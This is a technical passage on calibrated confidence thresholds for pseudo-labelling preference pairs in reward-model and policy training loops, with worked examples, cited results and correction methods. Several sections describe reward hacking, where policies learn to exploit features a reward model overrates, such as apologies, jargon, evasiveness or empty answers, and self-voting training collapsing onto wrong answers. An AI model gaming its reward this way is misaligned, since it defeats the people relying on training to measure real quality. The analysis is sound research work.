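The most direct evidence comes from an appendix on Conformal Labeling in *Model-agnostic Selective Labeling with Provable Statistical Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), another version of their paper on the method. They generated artificial data with ten classes, trained a classifier on 2,000 labelled examples and used another 2,000 for calibration. The classifier then labelled a pool of 18,000, with a target error of 10%. They retrained it on the first 2,000 examples plus the accepted labels and tested it on 5,000 new examples.

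| Classifier | Accepted labels | Error among them | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 6,142 | 9.7% | 64.92% | 69.60% |
| Neural network | 5,715 | 8.9% | 65.68% | 68.28% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 4,006 | 9.6% | 59.80% | 60.06% |

All three classifiers improved, but by very different amounts, even though their label error was nearly the same. XGBoost's gain of 0.26 points equals 13 test examples, which could easily be due to chance.

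The comparison also favors the pseudo-labels. The "before" classifiers trained on only 2,000 of the experiment's 4,000 labels, with the other 2,000 used for calibration. Training on those as well might have raised accuracy just as much. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they train on all the model's labels or on those above a fixed threshold.

It is unknown whether replacing a fixed threshold, such as 0.8, with a guaranteed one would produce a better reward model or policy, because none of the work on guaranteed thresholds described so far makes that comparison.

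A fair test would give both methods the same total number of human labels, so the fixed-threshold model would also train on the pairs that the other method sets aside for calibration. It would also need a run in which both thresholds accept the same number of labels. Otherwise, a difference between the trained models could come from the amount of data rather than its error rate.

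## Why the guarantee fails after the first round

The first-round guarantees depend on comparing calibration pairs with new pairs. If the two groups are exchangeable and the preference model has trained on neither, labels above a given threshold have the same error rate in both, apart from chance. Once a model trains on the accepted labels, this comparison can fail for four reasons.

| What goes wrong | Where it happens | What the proof requires |
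|---|---|---|
| The model has trained on pool pairs but not on calibration pairs | Fixed-pool loop | Swapping a calibration pair with a new pair makes no difference to the scores |
| Earlier thresholds, and so the training data, depend on the calibration labels | Both loops | The model doesn't depend on the calibration set |
| The policy writes different answers | Moving-policy loop | Calibration pairs and new pairs come from the same distribution |
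| The policy learns to write answers that the model overrates | Moving-policy loop | The same, but here the change favours confident mistakes |

### The model has trained on the pool

In the fixed-pool loop, the calibration and pool scores are no longer exchangeable after the first round. If a calibration pair and an accepted pool pair had swapped places before that round, the model would have trained on a different pair and would now score both pairs differently.

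Suppose a developer has 200 calibration pairs and a pool of 800, and the first threshold accepts half of each group. In both groups, 10% of the accepted labels are wrong. The model then trains on the 400 accepted pool labels, 40 of which are wrong, until it scores all of them above 0.95. It hasn't trained on the calibration pairs, so only 60 of them score that high, and 3 of those 60 have wrong labels. The measured error above 0.95 is therefore 5%, but the error among the 400 pool labels is still 10%. The developer might even loosen the threshold, thinking there is room for more errors.

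The size of this gap depends on how closely the model fits its own labels. He and colleagues restarted from the original weights each round and made a single pass through the data, which probably kept the gap small.

Models that train on their own majority votes provide clearer evidence. They answer a question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, when a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes that answer more likely, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right.

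*From the Inside Out* (2026) measured the effect on problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on its own votes, the share of votes for the winning answer rose much faster than when it trained on the correct answers. Vote share is a natural confidence score, but after such training a high share is weak evidence that the label is right.

### One calibration set for every threshold

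The second problem arises even if the model never trains on a calibration pair. The calibration labels determine the first threshold, the threshold determines which pseudo-labels enter training, and those pseudo-labels shape the next model. If the developer then calibrates the new model on the same pairs, the model is not independent of them. Prinster and colleagues explain that conformal methods can give a guarantee for a fixed policy, but using their output to select a policy creates a dependence that voids the guarantee.

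The damage is greatest when the developer uses the calibration set to choose between models. Suppose ten training methods each produce a model with a true error of 12% among its accepted labels, and each model accepts 200 calibration pairs. Each model has about a 16% chance of a measured error below 10%. If their mistakes were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of the ten measured below 10%, and the developer would probably pick that one. In practice, similar models make many of the same mistakes, so the chance is lower.

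Using the calibration set only to choose thresholds leaks less information, since each threshold is a single number, but an unrepresentative set can still bias later rounds. If the set has unusually few errors, the first threshold is too loose and lets more wrong labels into training. The same set then tends to understate the next model's error too. With a fresh set each round, a lucky draw in one round would not affect the measurement in the next.

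### The policy writes different answers

In the moving-policy loop, the calibration pairs and the new pairs contain answers from different policies, so they come from different distributions even if the prompts and the preference model stay the same.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this type of change feedback covariate shift. They define it by how the data arise:

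1. The first inputs and their labels are independent draws from one distribution.
2. These data determine a new distribution of inputs.
3. The next input comes from the new distribution, but the rule that gives an input its label stays the same.

Fannjiang and colleagues' main example is protein design. Researchers measure some proteins, fit a model to the measurements and use it to propose proteins that should work better. The model doesn't change how well a given protein works, but it affects which proteins they test next. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that the new inputs depend on the old data and come from a different distribution, so the scores are no longer exchangeable. Similarly, training a policy doesn't change which of two given answers people prefer, but it changes which answers they have to compare.

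The error can rise even if the policy doesn't exploit the preference model. Suppose 80% of the accepted pairs have a clear winner and 5% of their labels are wrong, while the other 20% are close calls and 30% of their labels are wrong. The overall error is 10%. If the next policy writes more consistently, its answers to a prompt may be closer in quality. If close calls then make up 40% of the accepted pairs, the same threshold gives an error of 15%.

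The error can also fall, for instance if the new policy makes fewer of the mistakes that the preference model misses. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) notes that without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will raise or lower coverage.

Pan and colleagues calibrate the reward ranges described in the previous section once, before policy training, and use them throughout training. Their coverage theorem assumes that the policy's answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers, and they acknowledge that a severe shift during training could make the ranges less reliable.

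### The policy finds what the model overrates

A policy trained on a preference model's labels produces more of the answers that the model rates highly. Some of these answers are good, but others have a feature that the model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy trained against such a model can raise its reward by apologising more.

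In the next example, a pair is exploitable if one answer has a feature like this. The preference model usually picks that answer with high confidence, but people usually prefer the other one. The table shows 100 accepted pairs before and after policy training, with the same preference model and threshold.

| Accepted pairs | Error rate | Pairs before | Wrong labels before | Pairs after | Wrong labels after |
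|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6% | 95 | 5.7 | 80 | 4.8 |
| Exploitable | 86% | 5 | 4.3 | 20 | 17.2 |
| All | – | 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 22.0 |

The error rises from 10% to 22%, although the model is just as accurate as before on each kind of pair. The error measured on the calibration set was correct for the first policy's answers, but that set contained few exploitable pairs.

A stricter threshold can raise the error rate, because the model is especially confident about the exploitable pairs. Suppose raising the threshold removes half of the 80 ordinary pairs and lowers their error rate to 3%, but removes only 2 of the 20 exploitable pairs. About 17 of the remaining 58 labels, or 29%, are then wrong.

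The usual training objective shows how quickly the share of exploitable answers can grow. With a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If exploitable answers score $\Delta$ points higher than ordinary ones, training to the optimum multiplies their odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Assume for simplicity that the odds of an exploitable pair grow by the same factor. Going from 5% to 20% takes a factor of 4.75, so $\Delta$ only needs to be about $1.56\beta$. Halving the penalty would square the factor, which would bring the share to 54% and the error to 49%.

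*CriticHack* (2026) uses this formula to predict which failures will become more common when a robot trains on a visual reward model. In its simulations, the robot's success rate could rise even as one kind of failure became more common. The paper also found that an evaluation of the reward model could hide errors on the cases that training amplified.

A calibration set may contain no example of the feature. If one accepted pair in 1,000 is exploitable, a set with 400 accepted pairs has a 67% chance of containing none. Policy training could still make such pairs common if their reward is high enough.

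### A bound on the lost coverage

Barber and colleagues prove a limit on how much coverage a conformal method can lose when exchangeability fails. It uses total variation distance, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and a distance of 1 means they never overlap. For ordinary split conformal prediction, the result is

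$$P(\text{set contains the human label})\ge 1-\alpha-\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_{\text{TV}}\bigl(R(Z),R(Z^i)\bigr).$$

Here $Z$ is the list of $n$ calibration pairs followed by the new pair, $Z^i$ is the same list with the new pair and calibration pair $i$ swapped, and $R$ replaces each pair with its nonconformity score. If the data are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change the distribution of the list, so the sum is zero. If the pairs are independent, each term is at most twice the distance between the distributions of calibration pair $i$ and the new pair.

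The bound holds for any data, but it is useful only when the distances are small. Barber and colleagues show that real drift can lower coverage. On Australian electricity data with a 90% target, a standard conformal method covered 85.2% of outcomes when the data were in time order and 89.9% when they shuffled the data, which restores exchangeability.

In the example with exploitable pairs, the distance between the distributions of accepted pairs before and after training is 0.15, because the share of exploitable pairs rises by 15 percentage points and nothing else changes. With a fixed threshold, the probability of any event can change by at most this distance, so the error can rise from 10% to at most 25%. This bound is close to the actual error of 22%, so knowing the distance would be useful to a developer.

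The developer doesn't know the distance between the old and new policies' answers. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating such a distance impractical without the probability densities of both distributions. A developer can often compute the probability of an answer under each policy, but the distance also includes changes that don't affect whether the labels are right. If the old policy started 20% of its answers with a heading and the new one starts 60% with one, the distance is at least 0.4, even if headings have no effect on the labels' accuracy. A policy usually changes in many such ways at once, so the distance between whole answers is likely to be close to 1 and the bound close to meaningless.

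Comparing scores instead of answers can reduce the distance a lot, since headings don't matter if they don't affect the scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further by using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller than total variation. However, these bounds use the scores of the human labels, so the developer would need human labels for the new pairs, and could then use them to measure the error directly.

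The bound also concerns coverage over all pairs, and a small change in coverage can mean a much larger change in the error rate among accepted pairs. Suppose the threshold accepts 40% of pairs and 10% of those labels are wrong, so 4% of all pairs are both accepted and wrong. A distance of 0.1 between the old and new pairs would allow this share to rise to 14%. If the threshold still accepted 40% of pairs, up to 35% of the accepted labels could then be wrong.

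Barber and colleagues state that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if new data bear no resemblance to the calibration data.

### Tests with unfamiliar models and altered images

Guaranteed thresholds have still held up well in experiments where the data changed. Jung and colleagues randomly split their chat pairs from ChatArena into two sets 1,000 times, with no model's answers appearing in both sets. Each time, they set the thresholds for their cascade of judges on one set and tested them on the other. Under the guarantee, the cascade could miss its target in up to 10% of splits.

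| Target agreement | Average agreement | Acceptance rate | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The cascade met the target in more than 90% of splits at every level. The main drawback was a lower acceptance rate. At a target of 85%, the cascade accepted 55.4% of pairs, compared with 63.2% when the same models wrote the calibration and test answers.

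Huang and colleagues tested Conformal Labeling on photographs brightened to five levels. With a 10% target, the error among accepted labels was about 11.7% at every level, although the classifier's accuracy on all photographs fell from 73.3% without brightening to 52.8% at the strongest level. With a 5% target, the error was between 5.5% and 6.0%.

The method missed both targets only slightly because the classifier's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Huang and colleagues' figures imply that the acceptance rate dropped from about 65% to about 43%, so the threshold rejected most of the additional mistakes. They describe the method as empirically robust to moderate shifts.

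### Why a change of models is an easier test

For accepted pairs at a fixed threshold, a short formula separates harmless shifts from harmful ones. Let $E$ be 1 if a label is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $w$ be how many times more common a given kind of pair is after the shift than before. If every new kind of pair also occurred before the shift, then

$$\text{new error}=\text{old error}+\text{Cov}(w,E),$$

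with the covariance taken over the old accepted pairs. The error rises only if the pairs that become more common are also more likely to have wrong labels.

Jung and colleagues assigned models to the two sets at random, and none of the test models had trained against the judges, so there was no reason to expect the test models to write more of the answers that the judges get wrong. Although the pairs changed, $w$ probably had little connection with $E$.

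Policy training creates that connection by making an answer more common in proportion to how highly the preference model rates it. In the example with exploitable pairs, $w$ is 4 for those pairs and about 0.84 for ordinary ones. The covariance is 0.12, which is the whole increase from 10% to 22%.

The brightened photographs also differ from policy training in that they made the classifier less confident where it was less accurate, so the threshold could filter out some of its mistakes. An optimized policy produces answers on which the preference model is confident even when it is wrong, and those mistakes pass the threshold. Neither experiment therefore shows whether a threshold's guarantee would still hold after a round of policy training.

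Testing that would require calibrating the threshold on answers from the starting policy, training the policy on the preference model's labels, and then collecting human labels on the new answers. The closest result described so far comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor, who found no sign that a policy had learned to exploit their judge in 100 training steps on maths. But when they used only hard problems, the judge overrated the policy's answers.

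### Reward over-optimization

Research on reward over-optimization examines what happens when policies train for longer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as a stage at which further increases in the reward model's score reduce the true reward. In the best-known experiments, published in 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, who would have had to judge answers throughout training. They trained policies on other reward models and measured how the gold reward changed.

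"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used KL divergence to measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point. The gold reward, which stood in for human preferences, first rose roughly with the square root of this divergence and then fell. Later work found a similar rise and fall with direct methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model.

Over-optimization isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The paper also cites 2025 research on choosing the best of several answers, in which, depending on the conditions, the true reward could rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

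*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses which errors do harm. The most obvious is scoring a bad answer higher than the best one, since training may then lead the policy to the bad answer. But a bad answer with a middling score can also do harm if it scores above the policy's current average. Training may then move the policy towards that answer and keep it there for a long time, even though better answers score higher.

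A reward model's results on existing data may not predict how well it works in training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research on reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. On validation data, these models consistently beat models that answer directly, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when the models were used to train policies. A calibration set is also a sample of existing answers, so a model that accepts more labels at a 10% target could still be easier to exploit.

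The survey also reports that retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but that the benefit diminishes with each repetition.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, shows what such a failure looks like. The reward depended on surface features of the answers and did not penalise avoiding a conclusion. It rose during training, but correctness did not. The model's answers became longer, with more citations and jargon, and it stopped committing to a position.

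The problem can occur without showing up in a labelled sample. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a model on both labelled and unlabelled data. Occasionally, the model exploited the reward on the unlabelled data while the reward on the labelled data still looked reasonable. When this happened, the model wrote little or nothing and gave no reasoning. The changes the researchers tried did not always fix it.

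### Models that train on their own votes

When one model both writes the answers and labels them, each round can change the policy and the labeller together. Most experiments of this kind use maths problems, where researchers can check the labels against known answers.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared training on majority votes with training on correct answers. At first, the votes worked as well or better on three benchmarks. With more training, the reward for matching the majority kept rising, but label accuracy and the model's performance on validation problems fell. The researchers saw this pattern across several methods and settings, and suggest it may be a fundamental limitation. Some other self-generated rewards failed differently, with rewards for an answer's probability leading to ever shorter answers and rewards for low uncertainty leading to repetition.

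Accuracy can fall suddenly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model's accuracy on new problems collapsed at about the same time as its reward and its divergence from the starting model jumped. The model had learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right.

How fast the labeller changes seems to matter. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tracked the accuracy of pseudo-labels from three kinds of labeller. When the current policy voted on its own answers, accuracy improved briefly and then fell almost to zero. It stayed nearly flat when the labeller was a frozen copy of the starting model, and rose steadily when the labeller was a copy that slowly updated toward the policy. A frozen labeller is safer than the policy's own votes, but it can't benefit from what the policy learns. The slowly updated copy did best in this experiment, though it could still pick up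 the policy's mistakes over a longer run.

ConsistRM is the main counterexample for preference data, since its pseudo-labels became more accurate at every measurement. Its vote includes past labels, which also keeps the pseudo-labels from changing quickly. Liang and colleagues think plain majority voting produced smaller gains because its labels became more biased late in training. When they replaced the bonus for similar critiques with one for the model's confidence in its own words, the average score on two benchmarks fell from 68.2 to about 65.5. They think the model had learned to be confident in wrong judgments.

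ConsistRM's label accuracy was highest at the last reported measurement, after 320 training steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would eventually have fallen. The majority-vote experiments also looked successful at first, and the model's own reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. A developer who watched only that reward, without new human labels, would have had no reason to stop training.

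## Extending the guarantee to later rounds

A developer can restore some form of guarantee in four ways. In a fixed-pool loop, they can label each part of the pool with a model that didn't train on it. In a moving-policy loop, they can reweight old human labels to match the new policy's answers, limit how far the policy moves, or keep adjusting the threshold as people check new labels. Researchers developed the moving-policy methods for other problems, such as protein design and stock prices, so a developer has to adapt them to preference pairs.

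### Cross-fitted labelling in a fixed pool

To recreate the conditions of the first round in the second, a developer can split the data:

1. Shuffle the pool and the calibration pairs together and split them into halves A and B, so that each half has its own calibration pairs.
2. Let the starting model label both halves, and set a separate threshold for each half from that half's calibration pairs.
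3. Train one copy of the model on A's accepted labels and another copy on B's.
4. Let the copy trained on A label B, with a threshold from B's calibration pairs. Let the copy trained on B label A in the same way.

The copy trained on A has used nothing from B, so B's calibration and unlabelled pairs are exchangeable for this copy, and the first-round guarantee applies again. If the ratio of expected errors to expected acceptances stays below a limit in each half, it stays below that limit in the whole pool. For a high-probability guarantee over both halves, the developer allows each half a failure probability of $\delta/2$.

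The split makes the thresholds stricter. Suppose the developer has 500 calibration pairs and accepts 40% of them. With the binomial bound, a 10% target and $\delta=0.1$, the undivided set can contain at most 14 wrong labels among 200 accepted ones. After the split, with $\delta=0.05$, each half can contain at most 4 among 100. Each copy also trains on half as many pseudo-labels.

The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a third round. The labels on A now come from the copy trained on B, so a model that trains on them depends indirectly on B and can't label B with a guarantee. The developer can instead run two separate loops, each relabelling only its own half, and have each loop's final model label the other half once. The final labels then have a guarantee after any number of rounds, but the labels inside each loop have none after the first round. Alternatively, the developer can split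 the pool into as many parts as there are rounds and always label a part that no earlier round has used. Every label then has a guarantee, but each pair is considered for labelling only once.

The developer can also keep the calibration pairs in the pool and withhold their human labels from training. People label a random sample of the pool, but the model treats those pairs like all the others, labeling them itself and training on its own labels. In the earlier example, training raised the model's confidence in all its accepted pool labels. It would do the same for the calibration pairs, so the measured error would be close to the true 10% instead of 5%.

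This works because the model can train on the calibration and new inputs as long as the combinations of score, prediction and true label remain exchangeable. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) states this condition for its own method. Reusing human labels that set an earlier threshold would break this exchangeability, so each guaranteed round needs new human labels. The threshold may accept few labels, because a model that has trained on all its own labels may be about equally confident in the right and wrong ones.

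### Reweighting old human labels

In a moving-policy loop, splitting the data isn't enough because the new answers come from a different distribution. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct for this if the inputs change but the right label for a given input doesn't. Here, the input $x$ is a prompt with two answers. Let $p(x)$ be its probability under the process that produced the calibration pairs and $q(x)$ its probability under the process that produces the new ones. Its weight is

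$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

To derive the method, imagine that someone mixes up the $n$ calibration pairs and the new pair, so that we know all $n+1$ pairs but not which is new. If pair $i$ is the new one, it came from $q$ and all the others came from $p$. The chance of this is

$$P(\text{pair } i \text{ is new})=\frac{q(x_i)\prod_{j\ne i}p(x_j)}{\sum_{k}q(x_k)\prod_{j\ne k}p(x_j)}=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n+1}w(x_k)} .$$

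The probabilities of the human labels cancel because they are the same under both processes. If all the weights are equal, each score's share of the total weight is $1/(n+1)$, as in ordinary split conformal prediction, where every rank is equally likely. If the weights differ, the developer gives each calibration score its own share. The new pair's unknown score counts as infinite, and the cut-off is the lowest score at which the shares of all scores up to and including it add up to at least $1-\alpha$. The prediction set then contains the human label with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

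With the ten invented pairs as the calibration set and an 80% target, the unweighted cut-off is the ninth score, 0.72. The scores of 0.72 and 0.91 belong to the model's two most confident mistakes. Suppose these two pairs each have a weight of 3, while the other eight and the new pair each have a weight of 1, for a total of 15. Scores up to 0.72 then account for 11/15 of the weight, or 73%. This is short of the target, so the cut-off rises to 0.91, where the share is 93%.

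Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They drew test points so that some conditions were more common than in the calibration data, and aimed for 90% coverage. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the test points, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

The accepted-label error needs a further step. Bai and Jin give each new label an e-value, a non-negative number $e_j$ computed from the calibration data so that

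$$E[L_j e_j]\le 1 ,$$

where $L_j$ is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Wrong labels therefore rarely get high e-values. A standard rule for a batch of $m$ labels is to accept the $R$ labels with the highest e-values, for the largest $R$ at which they are all at least $m/(\alpha R)$. For each accepted label, $1/R$ is then at most $\alpha e_j/m$. Adding this up over the wrong labels gives

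$$\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\le\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}L_j e_j ,$$

and the right-hand side is at most $\alpha$ on average. Bai and Jin extend their method to covariate shift. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) offers a related approach that reweights p-values like those in Conformal Labeling.

### Why the weights are computable for language models

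Finding the weights is usually the hard part. In the wing experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues could also estimate them well from unlabelled data, but each input had only five variables. A pair of long answers can vary in far too many ways for that estimation to work well.

Fannjiang and colleagues point out that designers often know the new distribution because they chose the procedure that creates it. The same applies to a developer who trains a policy. A language model writes one token at a time from probabilities it computes, and multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. If the prompts come from the same source and each policy writes two independent answers, the weight of a pair is

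$$w(x,a,b)=\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_1(b\mid x)}{\pi_0(b\mid x)} ,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the old policy, $\pi_1$ the new one, $x$ the prompt, and $a$ and $b$ the answers.

A guarantee can be much harder to give when the weights have to be estimated. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied when a system can guarantee both a maximum error among its accepted answers and a minimum acceptance rate after a covariate shift. Its methods could give this guarantee in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings with known weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. All the guarantees they gave held in both cases.

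Some ways of generating pairs make the formula wrong. Yuan and colleagues' procedure keeps the best and worst of four answers, so a pair's probability also depends on the grades of the two discarded answers. A developer could calibrate on randomly chosen pairs instead, but the guarantee would then cover only random pairs. Sampling settings that block unlikely tokens can prevent the old policy from ever writing an answer that the new one writes. The weight is then infinite, and old labels provide no information about that answer. The formula must also use the probabilities the developer sampled from, which depend on settings such as temperature.

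### When earlier labels influence the new policy

The derivation assumes that the new distribution doesn't depend on the calibration labels. Under feedback covariate shift, the distribution does depend on them, because different labels would have produced a different policy. Fannjiang and colleagues correct for this by changing the weights. For each old pair, they consider the policy that training would have produced if that pair had been the new one and the new pair had been in the training data. They then compute the old pair's weight using its probability under that policy.

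With 1,000 training pairs and two possible labels for the new one, this could mean training about 2,000 policies. That is practical for simple models, where a formula replaces the retraining, but not for language models. As an alternative, Fannjiang and colleagues keep the calibration pairs out of training. The new policy then doesn't depend on those pairs, so the ordinary weights apply. In a labelling loop, this also means that the calibration labels can't be used to set the thresholds for the policy's training data.

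Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the method to many rounds. Suppose the process starts with $n$ independent examples and then adds $t$ more, each from a distribution that depends on everything before it. The weight of example $i$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{\sigma:\,\sigma(n+t)=i}\ \prod_{j=1}^{n+t}p\bigl(x_{\sigma(j)}\mid z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(j-1)}\bigr)}{\sum_{\sigma}\ \prod_{j=1}^{n+t}p\bigl(x_{\sigma(j)}\mid z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(j-1)}\bigr)} ,$$

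where $z$ is an input with its label and $\sigma$ runs over all orders of the examples. For each order, the product measures how likely the process was to choose the inputs in that order. The weight is the share of the total that comes from orders in which example $i$ is last.

Computing this exactly soon becomes impractical. With 1,000 starting examples, it takes about a thousand terms after one new example, a million after two and a billion after three. Prinster and colleagues therefore use only the last few factors of each product. In protein design with a neural network, they started from 32 training and 32 calibration examples. Using the last three or four factors kept coverage at the target for all ten design steps, while methods that ignored the repeated feedback fell below it.

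Some of the resulting prediction intervals were infinitely wide. The equivalent for a preference pair is a set that contains both labels, so the guarantee holds but the developer gets no pseudo-label.

### How many labels survive the reweighting

Unequal weights make a calibration set less informative because a few pairs dominate it. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$\hat n=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

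The effective sample size $\hat n$ equals $n$ if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single pair has all the weight. In the wing experiment, coverage varied about as much with the weighted method as with ordinary conformal prediction on $\hat n$ points. The high-probability bounds in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also depend on the sum of squared weights.

For a rough estimate, suppose the logarithm of the weight is normally distributed over the old pairs, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average weight has to be 1, which fixes the mean of the logarithm at $-\sigma^2/2$. Over the new pairs, the mean is $+\sigma^2/2$. That mean is the KL divergence of the new pairs from the old ones, measured in nats. The average squared weight is $e^{\sigma^2}$, so

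$$\hat n\approx\frac{n}{E[w^2]}=n\,e^{-\sigma^2}=n\,e^{-2\,\text{KL}} .$$

A pair contains two independent answers, so its divergence is twice that of a single answer. The table gives the result for 1,000 old human labels.

| Shift per answer (nats) | Shift per pair (nats) | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 670 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 368 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 135 |
| 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3 |
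| 5 | 10 | 0.000002 |

After a shift of 1 nat per answer, 1,000 old labels are worth about 18 new ones, which would cost about $18 at a dollar each. A difference between policies that averages only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token answer. After a shift that large, only about four in a million old pairs have a weight as high as a typical new pair's, so a set of 1,000 almost certainly contains none.

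The problem may not be visible in the sample. The measured $\hat n$ can never be below 1, and it is too high when the sample misses the pairs with the largest weights. A developer should therefore also estimate the KL divergence from answers written by the new policy. This estimate requires no human labels.

Capping large weights makes the estimate less noisy but, as Pournaderi points out, also introduces bias. With a shift of 1 nat per answer and a cap of 10 on the weights, the calculation leaves out 28% of the new pairs' probability. If the labels in that part were mostly wrong, a 10% target would be meaningless.

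Any rule for choosing the cut-off can lose information, not just the weighted method. Pournaderi proves that for each rule, some distribution of scores makes coverage vary as if the calibration set had shrunk by a factor of about $E[w^2]$. This factor can be small when large weights are rare. In one of the paper's examples, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the data to 1%. The largest weight is 21, but the average squared weight is only 1.2, so the bound corresponds to about 830 of 1,000 labels. Keeping each old example with a probability proportional to its weight, so that the kept examples follow the new distribution, would leave only about 48.

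Weights on pairs that the threshold rejects matter less. In one family of simulations by Liu and colleagues, the number of human labels their method needed had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the variation of the weights within the accepted region, but only 0.03 with the overall effective sample size. The table could therefore be too pessimistic if the policy changed mainly on rejected pairs.

A developer might also compute each pair's weight from a short description, such as its topic, length and confidence score, instead of the full text. A change in style, such as added headings, would no longer affect the weights. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that such weights can reduce the variance if the description contains everything relevant to the label. This condition is hard to meet when the policy keeps changing. If the policy learns to exploit a feature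 missing from the description, the error rate rises among pairs with the same description, and the weights can't correct for it.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

*Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster and colleagues, limits the policy instead of only correcting the old labels. It assumes a safe starting policy $\pi_0$, whose average loss is below the limit, and a newly trained policy $\pi_t$. The method caps how much more likely an answer can become:

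$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\propto\min\bigl(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\bigr)$$

A very low $\beta$ gives the starting policy, and a very high one gives the new policy. Suppose 5% of the starting policy's answers have a feature that the preference model overrates, and training raises this to 50%. With $\beta=2$, the cap cuts the share of these answers to 10% and leaves the 50% without the feature unchanged. After rescaling, answers with the feature make up one-sixth of the capped policy's output.

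The developer finds the cap as follows:

1. Collect human labels on the starting policy's answers and keep them out of training.
2. Start with the lowest cap on a list and compute the weight of each old example under the capped policy.
3. Check whether the weighted loss, with an allowance for the new example, is within the limit:

$$\sum_i\tilde w_i\,l_i+\tilde w_{\max}\,B\le\alpha$$

4. If it is, try the next higher cap. If not, stop and use the last cap that passed.

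Here $l_i$ is the loss on old example $i$, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\tilde w_{\max}$ is the largest weight the new example could have. The weights add up to 1.

The developer can apply the cap without training a separate model. They draw an answer from the new policy and keep it with probability $\min(1,\beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$, drawing again if they reject it. When the cap is low, drawing from the starting policy instead means rejecting fewer answers.

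The cap also makes old human labels more useful. Under the same normal approximation, a policy that has moved 1 nat per answer leaves 18 effective labels out of 1,000 without the cap. Setting $\beta=1$ would leave about 400, and the developer would reject about half of the drafted answers.

The expected loss is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when the developer replaces one calibration example. With $\alpha=0.1$, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the limit is 0.118. This requires exact weights that account for all the earlier rounds, which are again too expensive to compute. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat the earlier policies as one mixture.

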